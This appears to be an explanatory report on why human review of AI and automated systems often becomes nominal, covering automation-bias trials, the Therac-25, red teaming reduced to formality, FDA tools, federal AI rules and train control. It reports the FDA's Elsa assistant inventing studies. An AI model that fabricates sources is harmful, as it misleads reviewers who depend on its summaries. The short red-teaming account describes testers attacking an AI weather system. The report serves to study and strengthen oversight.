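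Nominal oversight differs from misplaced adoption, where a check works but the larger risk is elsewhere. A hospital might catch every mistake in its billing software while nobody reviews its sepsis model. Nominal oversight also differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. Automation bias is a reviewer's error, and even a rested expert with plenty of time can make it under a well-designed check. If a reviewer immune to this bias would let just as many errors through, the fault lies in the check.

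### The argument for a human reviewer

Many governments rely on human review to make AI acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining that precisely. An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

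*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone uses it.

Having a person review each AI output is meant to catch mistakes before they cause harm. The reviewer needs enough time, information to check the output against, the skill to spot an error, the authority to overrule the AI and the willingness to disagree with it. A reviewer who lacks any one of these will let errors through.

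### Time

Suppose a program makes 600 recommendations during an eight-hour shift, and one reviewer has to approve them all. That leaves 48 seconds for each. If a real check takes four minutes, because the reviewer has to open the patient's record and compare it with the recommendation, the reviewer can check only 120. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who picks cases at random will catch about six of the 30 errors and approve about 24, even if a real check never misses anything.

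| Arrangement | Recommendations checked | Errors caught | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, cases picked at random | 120 | 6 | 24 |
| One reviewer, cases picked by a tool that finds half of the errors | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| Five reviewers | 600 | 30 | 0 |

The reviewer could instead spend 48 seconds on every case, which would beat random checking only if a quick look caught more than a fifth of the errors. Under any of these arrangements, the hospital could truthfully tell a regulator that a human approves every recommendation.

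More time would let the reviewer check more cases, but it might not make the reviewer more skeptical. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that findings are mixed on whether time pressure worsens automation bias.

### Information and skill

A reviewer also needs something to check the output against. A radiologist can look for bleeding on the same scan the software analyzed, but a nurse can't recalculate a risk score that combines more than 40 inputs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

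Designers often try to help by having the software explain its output. Green cites some studies in which explanations did not improve people's use of predictions, and others in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong predictions.

Expertise helps less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

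| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these results aren't failure rates for any real product.

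Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

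Doctors who received the unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received the altered advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

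The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment that did make that comparison, a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely. That effect is much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, so the size of the bias probably depends heavily on the task.

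One experiment found more hopeful results for trained people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other participants. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the other participants responded about equally to tested and untested advisers.

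Military education may explain some of this, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than a coin toss. People who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The cadets also knew more about AI, and the surveys took place in different years, 2022 and 2025.

### Authority and willingness to disagree

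Reviewers often already have the authority to overrule software, but they can use it to introduce errors as well as correct them. US judges can overrule programs that estimate a defendant's risk, and Green found that they regularly do, but usually in harmful ways, such as detaining people whom the program recommended releasing. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

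Courts can also approve a tool on the condition that it doesn't change their decisions. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk-assessment program called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the program can't improve sentencing if it can't alter any sentence.

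Even a reviewer with full authority may find it easier to agree with the AI. In an example from Toro-Tobon, a doctor judges a thyroid lump to be harmless, but the AI flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. But overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right, so a doctor who is fairly confident may still order the biopsy.

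Even a little extra effort can have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labeling data, and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. An agency could remove that imbalance by asking for a short written reason either way, at least for its riskiest decisions.

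Reviewers can accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, and both errors have killed people in military use of the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with radiation. Software ran the treatment, and a trained operator watched the screen and could stop it. The operator had much the same job as a person who oversees an AI system, although the machine did not use AI. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

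The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied more heavily on software than earlier models, which had hardware that physically prevented some overdoses. In March 1986 an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, entered the code for X-rays by mistake and changed it to the code for an electron beam. The speed of the correction triggered a software fault, and the machine delivered a huge dose.

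The screen then showed "Malfunction 54," which the operator's manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

Operators had grown used to dismissing error messages. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the machine let operators resume after most pauses by pressing one key. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified to being told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

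The operator in Tyler showed automation bias by trusting the machine too much. But the first overdose was over before any message appeared, so even a perfectly vigilant operator could have prevented only the second. The operator had the authority to stop the treatment but no information to distinguish this message from the harmless ones.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Each uneventful use can widen the gap until a disaster reveals it, as with NASA's O-rings. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but the idea fits the Therac-25 well.

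Three weeks later the same operator treated another patient in Tyler, and the machine delivered another overdose and showed the same message. This time the operator called for help immediately, but the patient later died. The hospital took the machine out of service. The manufacturer's engineers had failed to reproduce Malfunction 54 after the first accident, but the hospital's physicist and the operator eventually reproduced it and found that it depended on how quickly the operator edited the treatment data. The operator had been unable to protect patients during treatment but helped find the fault once there was time to investigate.

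### What effective review requires

Green doubts that better training or design can fully solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Institutions usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

A reviewer who is no more accurate than the software can still help if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the 600 recommendations are yes-or-no decisions, the software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 90%, and their errors are independent. If the reviewer decides each case before seeing the software's answer, the two will disagree on about 84 cases, with the software wrong in 27 and the reviewer wrong in 57. If the reviewer's answer always prevailed, accuracy would drop from 95% to 90%. If a specialist settled the 84 disagreements correctly, only three errors would remain, in the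 cases where both were wrong.

This works only if the reviewer forms an independent judgment. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to decide first. But a reviewer who decides all 600 cases first does all the work the software was supposed to save, and the specialist's time is an added cost. A hospital may find this worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but not for appointment reminders. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching oversight to risk, so that staff might audit administrative output afterward but check a diagnosis or treatment before anyone acts on it.

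Staff can sometimes correct software under ordinary working conditions too. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the software's errors. Human review therefore doesn't always fail, but the evidence does shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to rely on it. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed form of review works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm for important decisions. Green also thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they trust only on the condition that staff override it often.

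Gaube and colleagues would also spread the work among several people, so that a radiologist doesn't have to catch every error alone. The radiologist can correct one report, developers can look for patterns across thousands of reports and retrain the model, and a compliance officer can order them to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

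### Red teams and oversight after launch

Some organizations check an AI system by having a red team try to make it fail before outsiders do, while a blue team defends it. Ren and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that red teaming can become a formality. They interviewed 17 people in China who did such work or were closely involved in it, mostly at technology companies and universities.

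Eleven people described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it began just before release. At that stage, a serious finding can mean expensive redesign. One tester's team broke into a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that supplied data to its AI. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and angry managers ordered the team to stop attacking. The team had found a dangerous fault but lacked the authority to make anyone repair it. Another tester's boss hinted that their team should let the defenders win.

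Other teams worked from lists of banned words, including a government list of four to five thousand terms, and checked whether a chatbot would repeat them. Such a test could miss a harmful answer that used only permitted words. An engineer at an online shopping company said the firm aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out.

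These interviews show how a red team can lose its influence, but not how often this happens. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through referrals, more than half had under a year of experience, and most did not work in safety-critical institutions. The interviews also included better examples, such as a team testing a therapy chatbot that arranged for a human counselor when a user showed signs of distress.

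*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reviews 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight ends once the software is in use.

This claim goes beyond the evidence. Researchers writing about a tool's development and launch may not describe what happened later, so a mechanism could exist without appearing in the study. Yesil's article also does not name the review or its authors, which makes the claim hard to check. In the 2024 federal survey, by contrast, most hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch.

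Both findings could still be true, because a data team can track a model's accuracy without asking the nurses and doctors who use the model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that most hospitals that monitored their models did not track drift continuously. However, the review handles some of its figures carelessly, for example by calling 47.4% a majority.

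### How to detect a nominal check

The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* includes it among the things hospitals should monitor. In the example with 600 recommendations, a perfect reviewer would override 5%, while the reviewer who checks 120 at random would override 1%. But a 1% rate could also mean that the software is wrong only 1% of the time and the reviewer catches every error. To tell which, the hospital has to estimate the true error rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of recommendations.

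A high override rate can also mislead. Some of the guidance Green surveyed treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its recommendations, but a reviewer could satisfy such a rule by rejecting recommendations at random. The hospital therefore needs to know how many overrides were right. It can also look at how long reviewers spend. If a real check takes four minutes and most approvals take ten seconds, reviewers aren't really checking most of the recommendations they approve.

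Asking reviewers to record their judgment before they see the software's answer would help find the cause. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes measuring automation bias by counting how often people change a correct first judgment after seeing wrong advice. If reviewers were already wrong before the advice, they probably need more skill or better information. For a red team, the equivalent measure is how many of its serious findings led to a repair or a delayed release.

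Planted errors test the check more directly. The hospital inserts recommendations it knows are wrong, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before they can affect a patient. Airport security agencies also insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The test needs enough planted errors to give a useful estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch four of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. If they catch 20 of 100, the range narrows to about 13% to 29%.

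The planted errors also need to resemble the software's real mistakes, because reviewers may catch an absurd dose and still miss a plausible one. Properly checking 100 planted errors at four minutes each would take a reviewer almost seven hours, so a hospital would have to spread them over several weeks.

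## Regulators: using AI themselves and approving it for others

Regulators use AI in their own work and also decide what AI hospitals, railroads, power plants and manufacturers may use. They can apply their own tools in the wrong places, as hospitals can. When they review tools for others, they can approve a dangerous one or delay one that would have saved lives.

### Elsa and the tools that look for danger

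The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one of the best-documented records of using AI itself. In June 2025 it gave its whole staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarizing. The FDA also meant it to summarize reports of side effects and identify high-priority targets for inspection. The agency reported that by December more than 70% of staff were using it (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*).

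In a July 2025 CNN investigation, summarized in Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, employees said Elsa helped with meeting notes and summaries, but three also said it invented studies. One told CNN that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." NBC Palm Springs (2025) adds that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers needed to judge whether a drug or device was safe, and that staff did not have to use it.

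Those complaints concern the first version. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a platform that merges more than 40 of the agency's data sources, so staff no longer have to upload each document. The FDA says human experts verify all inputs and outputs, but its announcement doesn't include an error rate.

FDA officials gave one figure at a conference described in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026). AI helps the agency black out companies' confidential information in documents it releases to the public, with a reported accuracy of 98%. If that means the software handles 98 of every 100 confidential passages correctly, it would make 100 mistakes in a release with 5,000 such passages. A lawyer can catch them before the release, but the agency can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret afterward.

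The FDA had also been building tools to detect safety risks, some well before Elsa. Drug makers must send the agency a field alert report (FAR) when they discover certain quality problems in medicines already on the market. HHS's *FAR-based Facility Signal Detection Tool*, an entry in the health department's official list of AI uses, describes software that finds clusters of problems in flagged signals. Staff review the clusters and can order an inspection. HHS's *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support* describes another program that ranks the reports by risk for a human reviewer.

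| FDA tool | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa | Drafts, summarizes and searches documents | Available to all staff since June 2025 |
| Facility signal detection | Finds clusters of drug quality problems | In use since June 2024 |
| Removal of duplicate side-effect reports | Keeps one case from looking like several | Under assessment in 2024 |
| Signal detection in health records | Looks for harm that nobody reported | In development in 2024 |
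| Shrimp program | Looks for patterns that suggest fraud or contamination | Pilot in 2026 |
| One-day inspections | Picks low-risk facilities for shorter visits | Pilot from May 2026 |

The FDA adopted Elsa, its language model tool, much faster than its facility signal detection tool. The agency started work on signal detection in June 2019 and put it into use five years later. Its commissioner announced plans for agency-wide AI in early May 2025, and Elsa was running by June 2, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*. A language model comes ready-made, and an employee can check a summary against the original the same afternoon, while a tool for finding dangerous factories needs clean records of past failures, and it may take years to learn whether it works.

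The one-day inspections show why it is hard to find out whether the software's ratings are right. Suppose the FDA oversees 1,000 facilities, 50 of them dangerous, and the software rates 700 as low-risk, including five of the dangerous ones. Shorter visits to those 700 give inspectors more time for the other 300, which include 45 of the dangerous facilities. But a short visit is less likely to reveal a problem at the five, so the software will appear from the records to have rated them correctly. The agency could guard against this by fully inspecting a random sample of the facilities rated low-risk, but with a sample of 70 a year, it would inspect one of the five only every two years on average.

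### What the federal inventories can show

US agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses, and the 2025 lists contain 3,611 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 69%. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105% because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, several hundred fewer than the Brookings figure implies. The FDA's list grew by 148%, though Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* notes that some increases across the health department may come from new reporting requirements.

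An unofficial tally, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 818 uses (23%) in administration and information technology, 272 in health and medicine, and 79 in transportation. The lists are not enough to conclude that agencies have put AI into paperwork and neglected safety.

Agencies' lists of AI uses undercount paperwork. Under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form instead of listing each use. A chatbot that thousands of employees use for drafting may therefore be less visible in the lists than a small research project. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* also observes that most descriptions are about a sentence long, which is too little to judge how a tool affects anyone's safety. Like the hospital surveys, the lists do not measure how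 much harm each use could prevent.

The pattern at the FDA exists partly because AI tools are not ready for some tasks. In 2024 its officials said that AI could not yet replace experts in judging whether a drug had caused a patient's reaction, according to Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events*. In 2026 Steven Musser, a senior food official at the agency, said its tools still did not weigh the quality of the papers they summarized. They could report, for example, that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, even if the 100 were poor studies. They could also give different answers to the same question on different days. These faults matter more in a decision to recall a drug than in a meeting summary.

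But readiness can't be the whole explanation, because the facility tool was in use a year before Elsa. The gap in the FDA's measurements is more telling. The agency has published the share of staff who use Elsa, and officials say the tools save reviewers time. But neither the inventory entries nor the Elsa announcements include the comparable figure for a signal-finding tool, which would be the number of dangerous products it helped inspectors find sooner. Without that figure, the FDA could be using AI in the right places and be unable to show it. The National Hurricane Center, by contrast, scores every forecast model after each season.

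Changes in leadership could also slow the work. By July 2026 the commissioner and the chief AI officer who had promoted Elsa were gone, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports doubts about who was in charge of AI across the agency. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*).

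### M-25-21 and its 2026 deadline

The White House budget office tried to make sure that agencies check their riskiest AI. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the memo known as M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such AI has to:

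- test it before use, in conditions that reflect the real ones
- write an impact assessment and have someone outside the project review it
- monitor it for harm and for changes in performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- let people affected by a decision appeal to a human
- take feedback from users and the public

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document all this or stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede the agency's work.

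FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to meet the AI risk management deadline. Their positions shortly after the deadline varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from use |
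| NASA | Reported compliance, but had not finished monitoring plans or an independent review for its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Had listed no high-impact uses |
| Transportation; Health and Human Services; Homeland Security | Had posted no update and did not respond |

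FedScoop later reported that Homeland Security had posted its update in July. The Department of Transportation had not posted one, so the public had no current account of AI use at its agencies that regulate aircraft, railroads and cars, which are three of the country's main safety regulators.

The memo led Veterans Affairs to pull back four tools, but most agencies' testing fields are still blank. In AI Analytics' tally of the 445 high-impact uses in the consolidated lists, agencies reported finished testing for 45 and testing in progress for 82, and left the field blank for 318. A blank doesn't necessarily mean a breach, because many of these tools were not yet in use. Veterans Affairs alone listed 215 high-impact uses and had deployed fewer than half. But Brookings counted only deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information, though its count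 probably missed some agencies' April updates.

Agencies can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a tool is not high-impact. Of nearly 450 AI uses at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent, only two had the label, and neither was in operation. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* compares this with 59% at Veterans Affairs. The comparison is a little unfair because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, where AI affects patients directly, while much of HHS funds research or regulates. But HHS also stopped labeling tools that had carried an earlier version of the label in 2024, including one that processes records of children separated from their parents. Its stated reason was that this tool only extracts information and isn't a principal basis for any decision.

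That test suits a program that denies someone a benefit, but not one that searches for danger. The FDA's facility tool flags clusters of reports for staff to consider, and an inspector may then visit the factory, so the principal basis for any action is what the inspector finds. HHS accordingly classed the tool in 2024 as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. But such a tool fails worst when it misses a dangerous factory. Then nobody visits the factory or makes a decision, so M-25-21 does not apply. An agency with no tool for finding dangerous factories also does not have to assess the harm of not having one.

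Structural inertia is only one possible reason for the late and missing paperwork. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that each agency now has to build its own safeguards, which is harder for agencies short of money and technical staff. Homeland Security had also been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. However, an earlier GAO audit found that only 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. Agencies had also known of broadly similar safeguards since March 2024, and two years should have been enough to test a tool or switch it off.

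### Approving software that changes

Traditionally, a company seeking safety approval submits a finished product with evidence that it works. The regulator examines the evidence and, if it approves the product, the company sells it as submitted. If the company changes something important, it applies again. This works well for an artificial hip but badly for software that its makers could improve every month, because either the regulator reviews the same product a dozen times a year or patients keep getting last year's version.

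The FDA has avoided this problem in its own work. Athni reports that the agency switched Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini within about a year. A manufacturer that replaced the model inside a diagnostic device would normally have to show the FDA that the new one was as safe as the old one.

Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make to a device, how they will test each one, and what benefits and risks they expect. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

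For software that detects bleeding on head scans, a plan might allow retraining every six months on images from new scanners. The company would test each version on 2,000 scans new to the software, and release it only if it caught at least 92% of bleeds and cleared at least 88% of healthy patients. If a version failed, hospitals would keep the old one. A change of purpose, such as detecting tumors, would still need a new application.

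If the plan instead allowed each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could all pass and leave the software ten points worse than the version the FDA approved. NASA similarly accepted a little more damage to its O-rings after each flight. Comparing every version with the original, or with a fixed minimum, prevents this gradual decline.

### Watching medical AI after sale

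A change plan covers the company's changes to the software, but not drift in the hospitals that use it. The FDA depends largely on reports of harm to detect that drift. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about. This rule works for an infusion pump that stops pumping, but when software misses a bleed on a scan, no part breaks, and the hospital may record the case only as a radiologist's missed diagnosis.

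Other industries have the same weakness, as Ford's late discovery of two fatal crashes showed. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, the patient-safety researcher David Bates said that protection against many medical risks depends on voluntary reporting, which reduces harm less than it should. He hoped automated detection would find more of these risks. In August 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Hospitals can report an error there only if someone recognizes it.

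A regulator could pool results from many hospitals and detect a decline in software accuracy that a single hospital can't distinguish from bad luck. Suppose a hospital scans 40 patients with bleeds a year, and its software's miss rate rises from 5% to 10%. The hospital should expect four misses a year instead of two, but even at the old 5% rate it would see four or more about one year in seven. Across 50 such hospitals, misses would rise from about 100 to 200, which could hardly be luck. To detect that rise, the regulator would need the true diagnosis for every patient, including those the software cleared, and hospitals don't routinely send it this information.

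### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators faced the problem of approving software decades before modern AI. Most US reactors date from the 1970s and 1980s, and their safety systems used analog electronics. Digital replacements can detect their own faults and are easier to buy as analog parts become scarce. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not approve the first complete digital replacement of an operating reactor's protection system until 2010, at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

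The NRC's main worry was a common-cause failure, in which one hidden fault disables several backups at once. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail together once in a million attempts. Now suppose both run the same software, and 1% of each channel's failures come from a bug they share. Both will then fail together about 11 times in a million, even if each digital channel is as reliable as an analog one.

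This is a technical reason for caution, and companies can address it, for example by building a backup that does not use the same software. But a backup costs money, and it is hard to prove that two programs share no bugs. Utilities also had to pay to prepare an application without knowing how long the review would take, so many first modernized turbine and feedwater controls, where they could often proceed without the NRC's prior approval. That looks like misplaced adoption, but it also let them gain experience with digital equipment where a fault would not disable the emergency shutdown.

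Regulators are beginning to use AI in their own reviews. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that nuclear review has some protection against automation bias because it takes months or years, and several people check the work and write down their reasoning. But reviewers who see reliable output for months can lose the habit of checking it, and each may assume that a colleague has done so. Stein recommends that staff do some reviews without AI to keep the skill. The presentation draws on evidence from medicine, aviation and defense, and includes no trial with nuclear reviewers.

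### The EU AI Act

The European Union has tried to regulate AI across many industries at once. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires risk management, record keeping, human oversight and other safeguards for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The duties for AI inside products that already need safety approval were to follow on August 2, 2027.

The EU has since postponed both dates, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first, now start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The delay spares companies from guessing what the law requires, but it leaves people without the Act's main protections for 16 more months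 when they are subject to stand-alone systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Existing laws on medical devices and product safety still apply.

### Positive train control

US railroads have the longest record of a regulator and an industry adopting an automatic safety system. That system, positive train control (PTC), tracks a train's position and speed, calculates its stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not respond to a warning. It serves as an oversight tool because it checks for human errors that could kill people, though it does not depend on AI.

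In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) study automatic train control. The board repeated versions of this advice for decades. Burlington Northern tested a satellite-based system in Minnesota in the late 1980s but decided not to install it across its network.

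In September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. Congress responded the next month with a law requiring PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous cargo. In late 2015, with most railroads far from ready, Congress moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed extensions to 2020. The FRA announced in December 2020 that PTC was running on all of the roughly 57,500 miles where the law required it.

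There was no mandate for the first 38 of those 50 years, and cost explains much of that delay. In 2010 the FRA estimated that PTC would cost up to $13 billion over 20 years and bring less than $1 billion in safety benefits. The safety board counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented. Those accidents killed about 300 people, or roughly six a year. Spread evenly, $13 billion is $650 million a year, or more than $100 million for each death prevented, ignoring injuries and damage. Collisions at road crossings were killing more than 200 people a year, and PTC prevents few of those. On these figures, the mandate itself might be a case of adopting a safety tool in the wrong place. Its supporters could answer that the estimate leaves out the small chance of a far worse accident, such as a collision that releases chlorine gas in a city.

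After 2008, cost no longer determined whether railroads installed positive train control (PTC), though it still affected how fast they could do it. Technical limits became more important. A freight train can be over a mile long, and its stopping distance depends on its load, the slope and its brakes. Early software left such a large safety margin that it stopped trains unnecessarily. Locomotives also run on other companies' tracks, so dozens of railroads needed compatible equipment.

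Radio was a separate obstacle. PTC sends messages between trains, tracks and control centers, but Congress had set aside no frequencies for it. The big freight railroads bought some together, while passenger railroads in the crowded Northeast had trouble finding any. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission also held up thousands of antenna poles for about a year while it worked out how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites, so even a railroad eager to install PTC would have had to wait.

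Inertia is easiest to see where none of these obstacles applied. In May 2015 a northbound Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit, and derailed, killing eight people. PTC would have stopped it, but Amtrak had not yet switched it on there, partly because of radio problems. An older, simpler system could also have slowed the train, and Amtrak already used it at the same curve for southbound trains, which approached faster. Its engineers had assumed that northbound trains would enter the curve at no more than 80 miles an hour and would not derail at that speed. After the crash the FRA ordered Amtrak to protect the northbound track, and it did so within days. The older system was cheap and familiar to Amtrak, so neither money nor spectrum explains why the northbound track lacked it.

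### The regulators' defense

Regulators have reasons to adopt AI slowly that hospitals and railroads don't share. They use the power of the state, so they must be able to justify a decision to the people it harms. A company that receives a warning letter can demand the evidence and challenge it, and a court can overturn a decision if the agency can't give adequate reasons. A high ranking from software would be a poor justification, particularly if the software gives a different ranking the next day.

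Turow reports that FDA officials had publicly denied using AI for enforcement, but acknowledged at a conference that they used it in connection with letters about misleading drug advertising. Her law firm now advises companies to look for signs of AI reasoning in such letters and to contest conclusions that lack good evidence. The agency could lose cases it deserved to win if it can't show that a person checked the reasoning.

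Clumsy old systems can also protect people's rights. The FDA may not use one company's confidential application to judge a competitor's. When the applications were in separate databases, a reviewer would have been unlikely to mix them by accident. Merging more than 40 data sources makes it easier to spot a danger shared by several companies' products, but it also makes accidental mixing more likely. The FDA says it can trace which data Elsa retrieves, and a careful agency would test those retrieval records before expanding access.

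A wrong approval can also do widespread harm. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for more evidence on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in other countries. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide, and the US avoided most of the harm. A hospital that buys a bad tool endangers its own patients, but a regulator that approves one can spread the same fault across the country, and withdrawing the tool may take years.

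A wrong delay also affects the whole country, but its victims are harder to identify. If a regulator spends a year reviewing a better scan reader, nobody can tell which patients it would have saved in that time. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board could identify the accidents that positive train control (PTC) would have prevented, and Congress eventually acted partly for that reason.

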